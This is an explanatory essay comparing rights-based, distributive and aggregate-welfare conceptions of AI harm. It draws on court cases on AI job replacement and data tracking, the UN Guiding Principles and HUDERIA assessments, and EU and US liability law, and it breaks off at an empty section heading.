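# Rights, fair shares and total welfare: three ways of defining harm from AI

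## What are the three conceptions of AI harm?

Artificial intelligence (AI) can cause people to lose jobs, money and privacy, and some researchers think it could end human life. Experts rank these dangers very differently. They disagree partly about facts, such as how likely a catastrophe is, and partly about what counts as harm. Three conceptions of harm recur in the debate. The rights-based conception defines harm as a breach of what one party owes another. The distributive conception measures a harm by who bears the loss and how badly off they already are. The aggregate-welfare conception defines harm as a fall in total wellbeing, with gains set against losses.

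A dismissal in Hangzhou, China, counts as a harm on the rights-based conception but may well not on the aggregate-welfare one. In November 2022 a man the court identifies only as Zhou joined a technology company there as a quality assurance supervisor. He checked the output of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, for 25,000 yuan a month (about $3,640). The models then took over his job. The company offered Zhou a lower-level post at 15,000 yuan a month, and when he refused, it ended his contract and offered him 311,695 yuan in compensation. Zhou went to arbitration for more and won. The company sued and lost, then lost again on appeal. eHangzhou's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026) reports that Chinese law lets an employer end a contract after a "major change in the objective circumstances", typically an event such as a relocation or a merger.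 The appeal court held that replacing a worker with AI did not qualify, and that a post with a 40% pay cut was not a reasonable alternative.

Under the rights-based conception, this is clearly harm. The company owed Zhou his job unless certain conditions held, and it dismissed him even though they did not. How much it saved is irrelevant. An arbitration panel in Beijing had already called the switch to AI a business choice rather than an uncontrollable event, as Pak reported in *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026). A Guangzhou court later took the same view in a graphic designer's case. "Employers cannot shift the risks associated with normal technological updates onto employees," the judge wrote, according to Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026).

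Someone who holds the aggregate-welfare conception would add up everyone's gains and losses. Zhou lost a salary. The company presumably pays less for the same work, its owners keep some of the saving, and its customers may get some of it through lower prices. If those gains exceed Zhou's loss, the replacement did no harm in this sense.

It is harder to say whether the Hangzhou worker was harmed under the distributive conception, because his past income and his prospects support different answers. A senior worker on 300,000 yuan a year is hardly among the worst-off people in China. But Michigan Public reports that he is 35, an age that many Chinese technology companies consider too old, and quotes the labour scholar Eli Friedman, who thinks the loss "could have felt like a real existential crisis".

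Replacing a worker with AI may be unlawful in one country and lawful in another, even when the worker loses just as much. According to The Next Web's *China has decided that firing a worker because an AI can do...*, neither the United States nor the European Union has a protection equivalent to China's. The law firm Fisher Phillips disagrees in *Chinese Court Rules Employer Can't Fire Worker Because AI Took His Job* and sees similar standards in many places. French law does differ from China's, because it lists technological change among the grounds for redundancy, as the French news site Le Recul points out in *En Chine, licencier un salarié remplacé par l'IA est illégal*. In the United States, employees who sued Meta over layoffs in 2026 relied on a different right. According to Sellers (2026), in *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*, they allege that AI tools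 scored their productivity while they were on protected leave and that the company used the scores to choose whom to lay off.

A defender of the rights-based conception need not accept that harm stops at the border. *Rights*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes legal rights, which come from a society's laws, from moral rights, which rest on moral reasons. French workers might have a moral right that French law fails to protect, but someone would have to argue for that right, because citing the statute wouldn't establish it.

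### Harm, risk and wrong

In the most common philosophical sense, as Unruh states it in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, a person suffers a harm if and only if an event occurs that they would have been better off without. "Better off" refers to welfare, or wellbeing, which is how well a life goes for the person living it. If *w* is a person's welfare after the event and *w\** is what it would have been without the event, the size of the harm is *w\** − *w*. Economists usually cannot observe welfare, so they use income, or what people would pay to get or avoid something, as a proxy.

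The comparison is with what would otherwise have happened, which may differ from what came before. A worker is harmed if an algorithm blocks a promotion that would have raised her pay, even if her pay never falls. It also matters whether one counts harm in a single respect or overall. In Unruh's example, a footballer twists her ankle while scoring an important goal. The injury harms her, but the bonus for the goal may leave her better off overall.

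The definition has well-known trouble with omissions. A company that declines to give away its software leaves people worse off than if it had done so, but few would say that it harms them. LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) summarises a broader objection from the philosopher Adam Wingårdh, who argues that in most ordinary cases of harm, it is neither true nor false that the victim would have been better off without the harm. If he is right, the dominant definition fails for everyday injuries as well as for odd cases. People who want to quantify a loss still use this definition because they need a baseline to measure the loss against.

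Risk differs from harm because it includes the chance that nothing happens. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity (Cocito, Marquenie and De Hert, 2024, *Risk, Harm and Damage as Preset Rational Categories in AI Literature*). The simplest way to combine them is to multiply. A one-in-ten chance of losing $1,000 is an expected loss of $100, although the actual loss would be either $1,000 or nothing. *Name it to tame it*, from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, similarly distinguishes an AI incident, where harm has happened, from an AI hazard, where it could.

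People who write about AI often blur risk and harm. Pownall and Kanayama (2025), in *Risks vs. Harms*, found a Microsoft taxonomy that lists "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm, although a missing fail-safe hurts nobody until something fails. Their own definition of risks, as negative impacts that "will" occur, would be better with "may". They suspect that talk of risk sometimes suits companies because it moves attention from damage already done to damage that is still speculative. Waiting for actual harm can suit companies too. Microsoft's chief economist, Michael Schwarz, told a World Economic Forum summit in 2023 that "we shouldn't regulate AI until we see some meaningful harm", but that advice works only for harms that leave somebody time to react.

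A wrong is a breach of a duty, and it can occur without harm, just as harm can occur without a wrong. A better shop across the road can ruin a shopkeeper without wronging him, which lawyers call *damnum absque injuria* (loss without a legal wrong). A trespasser who crosses a field and leaves no mark wrongs the owner without causing any loss, which is *injuria sine damno* (a legal wrong without loss). The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg similarly distinguished between defeating a person's interests, which bad luck or a storm can do, and "invading" them, which only people can do. In law, "harm" usually means invasion, so storm damage is harm in the ordinary sense but not in this legal sense.

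Some philosophers think that harm has no neutral definition. Joseph Raz held that to call an act harmful is already to call it wrong, at least on the face of it, so that harm is a concept "acquiring its specific meaning from the moral theory within which it is embedded". Tahzib, in *What is the explanatory role of the harm principle*, points out a problem with that view. Many liberals use harm to explain which rights people have, and the explanation is circular if they need the rights to identify the harm. The rights-based conception therefore cannot justify a right to privacy by saying that violations harm people, if the harm is just the violation of that right. The justification has to come from something else, such as dignity or autonomy.

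### A right, a distribution and a sum

The kind of right that matters most here is a claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, person A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it. For example, an employee has a claim to wages, and the employer has a duty to pay them. The employer owes this duty to the employee in particular, so an employer who withholds the wages wrongs the employee and could not put it right by giving the money to charity. Some claims come from a contract, but others need no agreement, such as a child's claim against abuse, which places a duty on everybody.

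Every claim therefore needs a duty-bearer, meaning the state, firm or person who owes what the right protects. Mathias Risse, a Harvard philosopher, warns that rights become mere aspirations without identifiable duty-bearers. He says AI makes duty-bearers hard to identify because data collectors, model builders and the firms that use the models all contribute to one result. Risse also wants rights to act as limits where the stakes are lopsided and irreversible, as in the loss of liberty or the use of lethal force, so that people are protected even when the total outcome would be better otherwise. Human-rights assessors still rank violations by severity, which depends on how grave the impact is, how many people it affects and how far it can be undone.

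The aggregate-welfare conception measures harm by the fall in total wellbeing, while the distributive conception looks at who has what. Take two people with 10 and 90 units of wellbeing. One AI system would leave them with 5 and 90, another with 10 and 85. The total falls by five in both cases, so the two systems do equal harm on the aggregate-welfare conception. On the distributive conception the first is worse, because the person who had less loses out. Suppose a third system leaves them with 5 and 100. The total rises from 100 to 105, so there is no aggregate harm, even though the poorer person has lost half of a small share. Someone who thinks in terms of rights could not judge any of these cases from the numbers alone, because they would need to know whether anybody owed the poorer person those five units.

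The best-known argument for defining harm by fair shares comes from the American philosopher John Rawls. He imagined people choosing the rules of their society without knowing which place in it they would occupy, and argued that they would allow inequalities only where these give the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. Rawls meant this rule for a society's major institutions. Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that it should also cover AI systems, because they now help to decide who gets bail, welfare payments, housing and loans. Their effects on the worst-off therefore need particular attention.

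The argument for using total welfare is that it counts everyone affected, including a million people who each benefit slightly, whereas a method based only on victims leaves those benefits out. To put deaths on the same scale as incomes, economists use the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the amount people pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut.

### Who holds each conception

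Lawyers and human-rights scholars tend to favour the rights-based conception, and European law incorporates it. Cocito and colleagues show that the AI Act and EU data protection law both define problems mainly as threats to fundamental rights. They think this is too narrow. Following the philosopher John Dewey, they argue that a problem starts as a feeling that something is off, and that an official with a fixed list of rights will miss worries that are not on it. The same criticism would apply to using a fixed list of welfare losses.

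Fairness researchers, who study bias in automated decisions, lean towards the distributive conception. Welfare economists add up gains and losses, as do many longtermists, who hold that effects on the far future are a key moral priority. Research on AI has split along similar lines. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, describe a field that often treats catastrophes from future systems as its proper subject and bias or privacy as marginal. They would count work on any of these problems as AI safety, since it all aims to prevent harm, and judge each effort on its merits. That is a sensible boundary for the field, but it doesn't settle how to weigh a biased hiring system against a small chance of catastrophe, and people who define harm differently will judge those merits differently.

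Profession and conception match only loosely. Many lawyers weigh costs against benefits, and many economists apply equity weights, multipliers that make a dollar lost by a poorer person count for more. In eHangzhou's account of the Zhou case, the lawyer Wang Xuyang mentions that companies may benefit from efficiency gains, while the economist Pan Helin insists on fair treatment for displaced workers.

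The theories also overlap. John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, defined a right as something that society ought to defend a person in possessing, and he justified this defense by the general good. Rawls's theory includes a list of basic liberties alongside its rule about the worst-off, and Gabriel suggests that privacy may now belong on the list. One person can therefore hold parts of all three conceptions, though they sometimes give conflicting answers about the same facts.

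### Four cases

The four cases below make such conflicts easy to find. The figures are invented. They describe a country of about 100 million people and are round so that readers can check the arithmetic.

| Case | Who is involved | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A. Discrimination | 10,000 people from a disadvantaged group | A hiring system wrongly rejects them, and their yearly income falls from $20,000 to $10,000 |
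| B. Privacy loss | 50 million people who each earn $50,000 | A system profiles them without consent; each would have paid $5 to avoid it |
| C. Job loss | 200,000 workers, and 100 million others who each earn $50,000 | Automation cuts the workers' yearly income from $40,000 to $20,000 and makes each of the others $60 better off |
| D. Extinction risk | Everyone | There is a one-in-a-thousand chance that everyone dies |

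In cases A and C, the higher income is also the baseline, because the people would have gone on earning it without the system. The rejected applicants and the displaced workers both lose half their income, but the applicants started with half as much as the workers. "Wrongly" in case A means that the system mistakenly rejected people who should have got the jobs.

In case B, each person values their own loss at $5, or one ten-thousandth of a year's income. That figure measures only welfare, so the company that did the profiling may also have violated a right worth more than $5. Case C is the only one in which anyone gains. For every worker who loses $20,000 a year, 500 other people are $60 better off, and no employer is described as breaking a law or a promise.

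Case D is a risk, while the other three are harms that have already happened. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that everyone in the country dies, and otherwise nobody does. Multiplying that probability by the country's population gives 100,000 expected deaths, although 100,000 deaths is not one of the possible outcomes.

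## How does a human-rights assessment rank AI harms?

A human-rights assessment ranks harms by how severe they are for the people who suffer them. It usually starts from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. John Ruggie drafted the principles as a UN special representative, and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in 2011. They have no legal force of their own, but the UN expects every business to follow them. The Council of Europe has since adapted their criteria to AI.

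### Severity

A company that follows the Guiding Principles works out whose rights its activities could affect, acts on what it finds, checks whether the action helped and reports the results. Ruggie calls this process human-rights due diligence. Under the official commentary, companies should consult the people affected and consider the risks to them as well as the risks to the business.

A company's duties depend on its part in the harm. If it causes or contributes to the harm, it must stop and help to put things right. If it is linked to the harm only through a supplier or customer, it should press that partner to change, but it need not provide a remedy itself. A developer that sells a biased hiring model may owe the rejected applicants a remedy. If an employer misuses a sound model, the developer may only have to press the employer to stop.

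A company that can't deal with every harm at once should start with the most severe. *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), a United Nations guide to the principles, defines severity by three criteria. Scale is the gravity of the harm, and scope is the number of people affected, now or later. Irremediability is any limit on restoring those people to a situation at least as good as the one they were in before.

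Money counts as a remedy only as far as it can restore what people had, so back pay can make up for lost wages but no payment can make up for a death. Delay matters too, because workers who wait too long for a ruling on an unfair dismissal may have to move away for other work, which makes them harder to reinstate. A harm can be severe on one criterion alone. The guide has no formula for combining the three criteria, and it treats severity as relative, so a company compares each harm with the others it has found.

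Probability matters less in a human-rights assessment than in ordinary risk assessment. Suppose a company faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that kills 500 people and a near-certain accident that kills one. The first has an expected toll of half a death and the second about one, so a conventional assessor would deal with the second first. The United Nations guide does not allow a company to give a severe harm lower priority merely because it is unlikely. That protects people from managers who dismiss disasters as improbable, but the guide sets no minimum probability, so taken literally it would let any imaginable catastrophe go to the top of the list.

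The ranking only determines the order in which a company addresses harms. Once the company has dealt with the gravest harms, it has to move on to the next, and it remains accountable for all of them.

A company also cannot make up for violating one person's rights by helping someone else. According to the guide, there is "no equivalent of a carbon off-set" for harm to human rights. If a firm's hiring software rejects people because of their ethnicity, the firm can't cancel that out by giving free software to schools. On the aggregate-welfare conception it could, if the schools gained enough. The rule is less absolute for governments, which, according to the official commentary, sometimes have to balance the different needs of society, for example when they regulate business.

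### HUDERIA step by step

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states, has turned these criteria into a method for AI called HUDERIA. The method is voluntary, and public bodies and companies can use all or part of it. *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) sets out four elements: risk analysis, stakeholder engagement, assessment and mitigation.

A hypothetical welfare agency wants software to flag benefit claims for possible fraud. It has a million claimants, 20,000 of whom are cheating. The software flags 80% of the cheats, which is 16,000 people, and 3% of the honest claimants, which is 29,400. It classifies nearly 97% of claimants correctly, yet almost two-thirds of the people it flags are honest.

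The agency's team starts with the risk analysis. It describes what the software is for and whom it could affect, then looks for conditions that make harm more likely. One is the use of past records. If investigators used to concentrate on poor neighbourhoods, they will have found more fraud there, and software that learns from their records may direct them to the same areas. Another is the choice of statistics. The Council of Europe warns against relying on accuracy alone, and the 97% figure shows why. The team also has to consider that caseworkers may come to trust the software and approve whatever it flags, which would give the agency what the Council calls an "illusory" sense of human oversight.

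Next, the team works out which rights are at stake. HUDERIA lists 17 areas of concern and, in a second list, matches them to sectors. It matches seven to public benefits, including privacy, discrimination, property and children. The entry on social security covers almost exactly this case, describing AI that detects wrongly paid benefits so that the authority can reclaim them. It notes that mistakes can be severe and often affect vulnerable people.

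The team then rates each possible harm by its gravity, scope, reversibility and probability. HUDERIA does not prescribe a rating method, so the team may use a numerical score, a matrix or written rules, and two competent teams could rank the same harms differently. In the triage that follows, the team uses the ratings to decide whether to drop the assessment because the risks are slight, abandon the software or carry on.

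The next step is stakeholder engagement, which the agency can choose to skip. The team identifies the groups most at risk and those with the least influence over the design, such as claimants with disabilities or poor command of the language. It also considers how its members' backgrounds might limit what they notice. For example, salaried officials may need claimants to tell them what happens to a family whose benefits stop for three weeks.

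The team uses that information to make a fuller assessment. It first asks how each harm could come about. A false flag might lead to a letter, then a suspended payment, then unpaid rent. The team then rates the four variables again. On scope, it considers what share of each group the software would affect as well as the total number. If the software wrongly flags 4,000 of the 10,000 single parents among the claimants, single parents are highly exposed, even though most of the 29,400 wrongly flagged people belong to other groups. On reversibility, it considers how much effort recovery would take for different people. The agency can repay a suspended benefit within days, but it may be unable to get an evicted family its home back.

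In the mitigation plan, the agency chooses among four responses, in order of preference:

1. Avoid the harm, for example by never suspending a payment on the strength of a flag.
2. Mitigate it, for example by having a caseworker check every flag against the original documents.
3. Restore people to their earlier position, by repaying the money and clearing their record.
4. Compensate them when nothing else is possible or effective.

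Compensation comes last because it leaves the harm in place. Under HUDERIA, the agency should prevent a $1,000 loss rather than pay $1,000 to the person who suffers it, though an economist might be indifferent between the two. The agency should also repeat the assessment from time to time, since the claimants, the rules and the software will change.

### Weighing benefits against risks

At triage, the team must answer what the Council of Europe calls "zero questions", which help it decide whether to build the system at all. It considers whether existing methods would solve the problem better, whether the system would do what the agency needs, whether the data are good enough and whether the agency can afford proper safeguards. It also considers how people might misuse the system and whether its effects would be equitable across groups. The questions are meant to establish whether the benefits,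 including any social gains beyond the system's main purpose, outweigh the risks.

This is welfare reasoning within a human-rights method. In the example, the team would weigh the money recovered from 16,000 cheats against the distress of 29,400 honest claimants. The question about equitable effects also brings in the distributive conception, because the same number of false flags could be spread evenly or fall mostly on the poor.

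The Council of Europe also requires the team to ask, separately from weighing benefits against risks, whether using the system is incompatible with respect for human rights. If it is, the agency can stop there. Together, the two tests are consistent with the rule against offsetting, because benefits count only in deciding whether an otherwise permissible system is worth having.

In practice, the agency may find it hard to judge compatibility with rights separately from the system's benefits. It can estimate how much money it will recover, but incompatibility with rights is a legal judgement that officials may disagree about, and HUDERIA contains no threshold for it. A team under pressure to save money could treat a favourable balance of benefits as evidence that the system is compatible with rights.

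### What EU law requires

HUDERIA is voluntary, but some organisations in the European Union will have to assess rights by law. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* reproduces the original wording of the duty. The duty falls on deployers, the organisations that use a system, rather than on developers, and covers high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as deciding who gets public benefits. Public bodies and private companies that provide public services must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use such a system, unless it manages critical infrastructure. Any organisation that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance must do the same.

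The welfare agency would have to describe:

- how it will use the software, for how long and how often;
- which groups of people the software is likely to affect, and the specific risks to them;
- how humans will oversee the software;
- what the agency will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

The agency would then send the results to the market surveillance authority, the regulator that checks products on sale. Article 27 is narrower than HUDERIA. It does not require the agency to rank the risks by severity, consult claimants or weigh benefits against risks, and it contains no test for when to abandon the software.

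The duty also does not cover many private employers. Hiring systems are on the Act's high-risk list, but a private company that provides no public service does not have to do an Article 27 assessment before using one. If the employer in case A, the discrimination case, is an ordinary private firm, the duty does not apply.

EU legislators postponed the high-risk rules in 2026 through amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the final text came out on 24 July and took effect three days later, less than a week before the high-risk rules were due to apply. Obligations for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A system already on the market by then is exempt unless someone substantially modifies it afterwards, but systems intended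 for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A welfare agency that buys its software in 2027 may therefore have until August 2030 to comply.

The Omnibus also changed Article 27. Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI* describes "greater allowances" for the assessments, which suggests that the duty survives in a looser form. The original wording already allowed deployers to build on a data protection assessment that met part of the duty. Digital-rights groups opposed the whole package, which EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026) calls a rollback of safeguards "before they even apply".

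Reusing a data protection assessment saves work, but it could narrow what organisations look at. For a 2025 report, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed developers and users of high-risk AI. It found that they knew about data protection and, to some extent, discrimination, but knew much less about how to assess other rights. Interviews can't establish how common this is, but an organisation that starts from its data protection file may carefully describe who can see a claimant's records and overlook what happens if the claimant can't pay the rent.

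### Can rights be certified like product safety?

The AI Act borrows much of its structure from product-safety law. Developers of high-risk systems can show they comply by meeting technical standards, much as toy makers do. The legal scholars Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit have warned that a law that mixes product safety with fundamental rights may deliver too little of either.

There are good reasons to doubt that a developer can certify respect for rights in this way. A laboratory can measure the lead in a toy, and the result holds in every home. But whether fraud software violates anyone's rights depends on facts outside the software: what the agency does with the flags, whether claimants can challenge them, and whether the agency had a sufficient reason to collect the data. Standards also allow some error. A regulator might accept a 3% error rate as good engineering, but each of the 29,400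 honest claimants could still object that the agency had no right to suspend their benefits.

Defenders of the Act can reply that prevention needs some form of grading. A court can examine one violation in detail after it has happened, but a regulator with limited staff has to decide in advance which of thousands of systems to inspect. It can't do that if it treats every possible violation as equally urgent. Human-rights lawyers accept this when they use severity to set priorities.

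The reply justifies using grades to decide what to check first, but not treating a good grade as permission to violate the rights of the people who fall within the tolerance. Article 27 partly meets the objection, since it places the duty on the organisation that uses the system and knows the setting. But the article sets no standard for when the risks are unacceptable, so much will depend on what regulators do with the results.

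### Ranking the four cases

Applied to the four invented cases, the UN criteria put extinction first and discrimination second.

| Case | Gravity for each person | People affected | Can it be undone? | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D. Extinction risk | Death | Everyone | No | 1 |
| A. Discrimination | Loss of half of a $20,000 income, through unequal treatment | 10,000 | Partly, with jobs and back pay | 2 |
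| B. Privacy loss | Slight | 50 million | Only in part, if others have copied the profiles | 3 |
| C. Job loss | Loss of half of a $40,000 income | 200,000 | Partly, with new work | Depends on whether it affects a right |

Case D scores the maximum on all three criteria. Its probability of 1 in 1,000 does not lower its rank, because a low probability alone can't reduce the priority of a severe harm.

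The order of A and B is less certain. The privacy loss affects 5,000 times as many people, and scope alone can make a harm severe. I expect most assessors to rank discrimination higher because each person loses much more, and because the United Nations lists systematic discrimination among practices generally considered gross human-rights abuses. An assessor who thinks the hiring system made isolated mistakes would have less reason to rank discrimination above the privacy loss.

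Case C is difficult because assessors rank only effects on human rights by severity, and it isn't clear that case C has any. The UN guide counts an action as a human-rights impact if it "removes or reduces" someone's ability to enjoy their rights. No employer in case C breaks a law or a promise, and workers on $20,000 a year may still have an adequate standard of living. If so, the assessor would leave their loss out of the ranking. If the assessor does find an effect on a right, case C could move up to second place, because it affects 20 times as many people as case A. But human-rights assessors are also supposed to consider that the rejected applicants were poorer and belong to a disadvantaged group.

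In the published lists of AI risks, however, discrimination and privacy are more prominent than extinction. Each has its own area among HUDERIA's 17. Job loss gets a few words in the area on labour, which is mostly about workplace surveillance and unfair decisions. Extinction does not appear. The area on physical integrity cites the right to life, but its examples are harms such as opaque decisions, faulty design and manipulation. The UN human rights office's B-Tech Project, which applies the Guiding Principles to technology companies, has a taxonomy of generative AI risks with headings for discrimination, privacy and work, but none for extinction.

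The list probably omits extinction because HUDERIA is designed for one system in one setting, such as fraud software in a welfare agency. An extinction risk might come from a model with no particular setting, or from competition among several developers, and then no single assessment would be the obvious place to record it. The omission doesn't mean that the Council of Europe has ruled extinction out, since it describes the list as illustrative and open-ended and tells assessors to consider the combined effects of several systems and the effects on future people.

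Even if an assessor recorded the risk, HUDERIA might not rank it first. A team may end the assessment at triage if the harms it has identified are "insignificant or unlikely", and a team could well call a 1 in 1,000 chance unlikely. The UN guide would make the same risk the top priority.

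## What happens when no victim or wrongdoer can be identified?

A human-rights assessor can record a harm without naming a victim, but a court generally can't, because somebody has to bring the case and somebody has to answer it. Many of the harms people expect from AI affect each person so slightly or indirectly that no individual can show a distinct injury. Others have many victims but no obvious duty-bearer.

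### Standing in US federal courts

Anyone who sues in a US federal court must show standing, a personal stake in the outcome. The requirement comes from Article III of the Constitution, which limits federal judges to "Cases" and "Controversies". Plaintiffs must show that they have suffered or imminently face a concrete injury of their own, that the defendant is probably the cause, and that a court could probably remedy it.

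The leading case on concrete injury concerned an automated alert that TransUnion, a credit-reporting company, sold to businesses. The alert flagged customers whose names matched a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The software compared only first and last names. In 2011 a California car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez, saying he was on a "terrorist list", and his wife had to buy the car in her own name. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts. A jury found that TransUnion had broken federal credit-reporting law and awarded the group more than $60 million, which an appeals court cut to about $40 million.

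In the US Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), a five-justice majority held that most of these people could not sue. TransUnion had sent the reports of 1,853 of them to other businesses. The majority likened this to defamation, so those people could claim damages for the company's careless procedures. The other 6,332 could not, because TransUnion had not sent their reports to any potential creditor during the seven months at issue. The majority compared their files to an insulting letter left in the writer's desk drawer.

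The 6,332 plaintiffs also argued that the alerts had put them at risk, since TransUnion might have sent the alerts out at any moment. The majority compared them to a woman who drives home just ahead of a reckless driver. She can sue him if he crashes into her, but she has no damages to claim if she gets home safely. A risk might support damages if it caused some separate harm, such as distress, but the plaintiffs had no evidence that the 6,332 even knew about the alerts. People at risk can sometimes get an injunction, a court order to stop the danger, if the harm is imminent and substantial enough.

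The reckless-driver argument works only if someone is left to sue after the crash. In case D, the extinction case, nobody could ever claim damages, because either no one dies or everyone does. The threat of damages would give a developer no reason to reduce the risk. An injunction could, but a judge might not regard a 1 in 1,000 chance as substantial.

Congress had given each consumer a right to reasonable care over their credit file, and the majority assumed that TransUnion had violated it in all 8,185 cases. They still held that "an injury in law is not an injury in fact", and so did not adopt the rights-based conception of harm. Otherwise, they reasoned, Congress could let almost anyone sue over almost any violation of federal law, and private lawyers would take over enforcement decisions that belong to the government. Justice Clarence Thomas's dissent was closer to the rights-based conception.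 He argued that people could historically sue over a violated private right, such as a trespass on their land, without showing any damage.

### Suits over AI and online tracking

A court applied this rule to two Google users who sued over Gemini, the company's AI model. They said that Google had switched Gemini on by default in its email, chat and video services, where it could read private messages. In July 2026 Judge Noel Wise dismissed the case because, according to Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026), the users had not alleged that Gemini tracking had affected their own data. She gave them 21 days to amend their complaint. She also refused an injunction, since the users could remove the risk by turning the feature off. Wen, a lawyer at a firm that defends technology companies, concludes that plaintiffs must allege what an AI tool did, not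 only what it could do.

That last point is reasonable, because a judge who accepted "could" would have to allow a suit from anyone with the feature switched on. But the rule requires users to supply facts that only Google is likely to have. Wise noted that they had not seen Gemini use their data, for example in targeted advertisements. If a system read people's messages and left no visible trace, they would have nothing to put in the complaint.

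The Ninth Circuit's *Popa v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), a federal appeal ruling, concerned simpler software. Ashley Popa sued under a Pennsylvania wiretapping law after a Microsoft program recorded her clicks and mouse movements on a pet-supplies website so that the shop could replay her visit. The judges compared the program to a store clerk who watches shoppers to see which aisles are popular. They found "no free-roaming privacy right" in the common law, only four specific privacy torts, and saw nothing in Popa's visit that resembled the highly offensive intrusions those torts cover. They left room for a different result if a program collected sensitive medical or financial information. That exception might matter for an AI system, which can infer an illness or a debt from records that look as harmless as Popa's.

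Hua (2026), in *How Close Is Close Enough*, read 579 federal rulings from 2018 to 2024 on claims under privacy statutes to test some commentators' prediction that *TransUnion* would severely weaken the enforcement of privacy law. Judges found a concrete injury in 63.4% of the rulings before *TransUnion* and 56.9% of those after it. The rate fell to 47% in 2022 but returned to 63% by 2024, perhaps because lawyers had learned to write better complaints.

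Debt collection cases account for the entire overall fall. Under the federal law on abusive debt collectors, the success rate dropped from 72% to about 24%, while the number of rulings tripled from 32 to 98. Without those cases, the rate rose from 62% to 69% in Hua's figures. However, the success rate fell under California's Invasion of Privacy Act, one of the laws the Gemini users relied on. Judges found a concrete injury in eight of nine rulings before *TransUnion* and in 22 of 35 afterwards.

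Hua's figures leave out people who never sued because a lawyer told them they would lose. Some claims also failed despite a clear violation. A South Carolina law forbids websites to demand six or more digits of a social security number unless they also use a safeguard such as a password. One company demanded those digits without a safeguard from people checking whether a data breach had affected them, but a federal appeal court found no concrete harm. Hua points out that such plaintiffs can try state courts, which don't have to follow Article III.

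### Compensation in the European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, grants compensation for "material or non-material damage". Claimants must show an injury, but it doesn't need a historical parallel. The leading case concerned Österreichische Post, an Austrian company that used an algorithm to estimate people's political leanings from social and demographic data. It inferred that one man had a strong affinity with a particular party. The company never passed this on to anyone, which put him in much the same position as the 6,332 Americans. He said he felt upset and exposed, and asked for €1,000.

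The dispute reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the court ruled that claimants must prove a breach of the GDPR, damage and a causal link between the two, so a breach alone does not entitle them to compensation. Austrian judges had turned the man down because his feelings were not serious enough, but the CJEU ruled that non-material damage does not have to reach any threshold of seriousness (press release, *Mere infringement of the GDPR does not give rise to a right*, 2023).

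Courts have since had to decide whether losing control of one's data is itself a form of damage. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in November 2025 that it is, in a case about a music streaming service whose users' data had appeared on the darknet (Clyde & Co, *GDPR damages after darknet publication*, 2026). The CJEU's *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026) may be stricter. As the law firm Freshfields reads it, loss of control can cause damage, but the claimant must still prove that damage. On the same reading, uncertainty about whether a company has processed one's data can also cause damage, which could help European users in the position of the Gemini plaintiffs, who did not know what the system had read.

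The sums are small. In 2025 an EU court awarded a man €400 because the European Commission had unlawfully sent his data to the United States. Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg* describes the ruling as the first of its kind and under appeal. In case B, the privacy case, each of the 50 million people puts the loss at $5. Because there is no threshold, a European court could in principle compensate them, but nobody would sue alone for $5.

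The European Commission also tried to help people injured by AI systems they can't inspect. Its proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have let judges order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI. It would also have let them presume, in some circumstances, that a company's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

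The new Product Liability Directive keeps some of these ideas. It applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. Manufacturers are liable for defects even if they took reasonable care, and judges may presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. But the directive covers only death, physical or medically recognised psychological injury, damage to property and loss of data, so it excludes discrimination, privacy loss and purely financial loss. Of the four cases, only case D involves a listed harm, death, and it would leave no survivors to claim compensation.

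### Individual, collective and societal harm

The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha argues in *Beyond the individual* (2021) that European AI policy focuses too much on individual victims. Like Feinberg, she treats harm as a wrongful setback to an interest, and sorts harms by whose interest is set back. Individual harm sets back the interests of a particular person, collective harm those of a group, and societal harm those of society at large. Society's interests may be more than the sum of its members' interests.

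One facial recognition system could cause individual, collective and societal harm. If police arrest a man because the system mistook him for someone else, he suffers an individual harm. If it makes that mistake more often with black people, black residents suffer a collective harm, because even those whom the police never stop have reason to avoid streets with cameras. White residents whom the system recognises perfectly still have an interest in living under a police force that treats people equally, and damaging that interest is a societal harm.

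Smuha gives several reasons why enforcing the law can't be left to individuals alone. They may not know that an AI system has affected them, or the effect on each person may be too slight to justify a lawsuit. They may even benefit from a system that harms society. For example, a viewer might enjoy the videos that a divisive recommendation algorithm selects.

Her typology widens the range of victims but still requires a wrong, so it covers harms with no identifiable victim better than harms with no wrongdoer.

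### Injuries that only statistics can show

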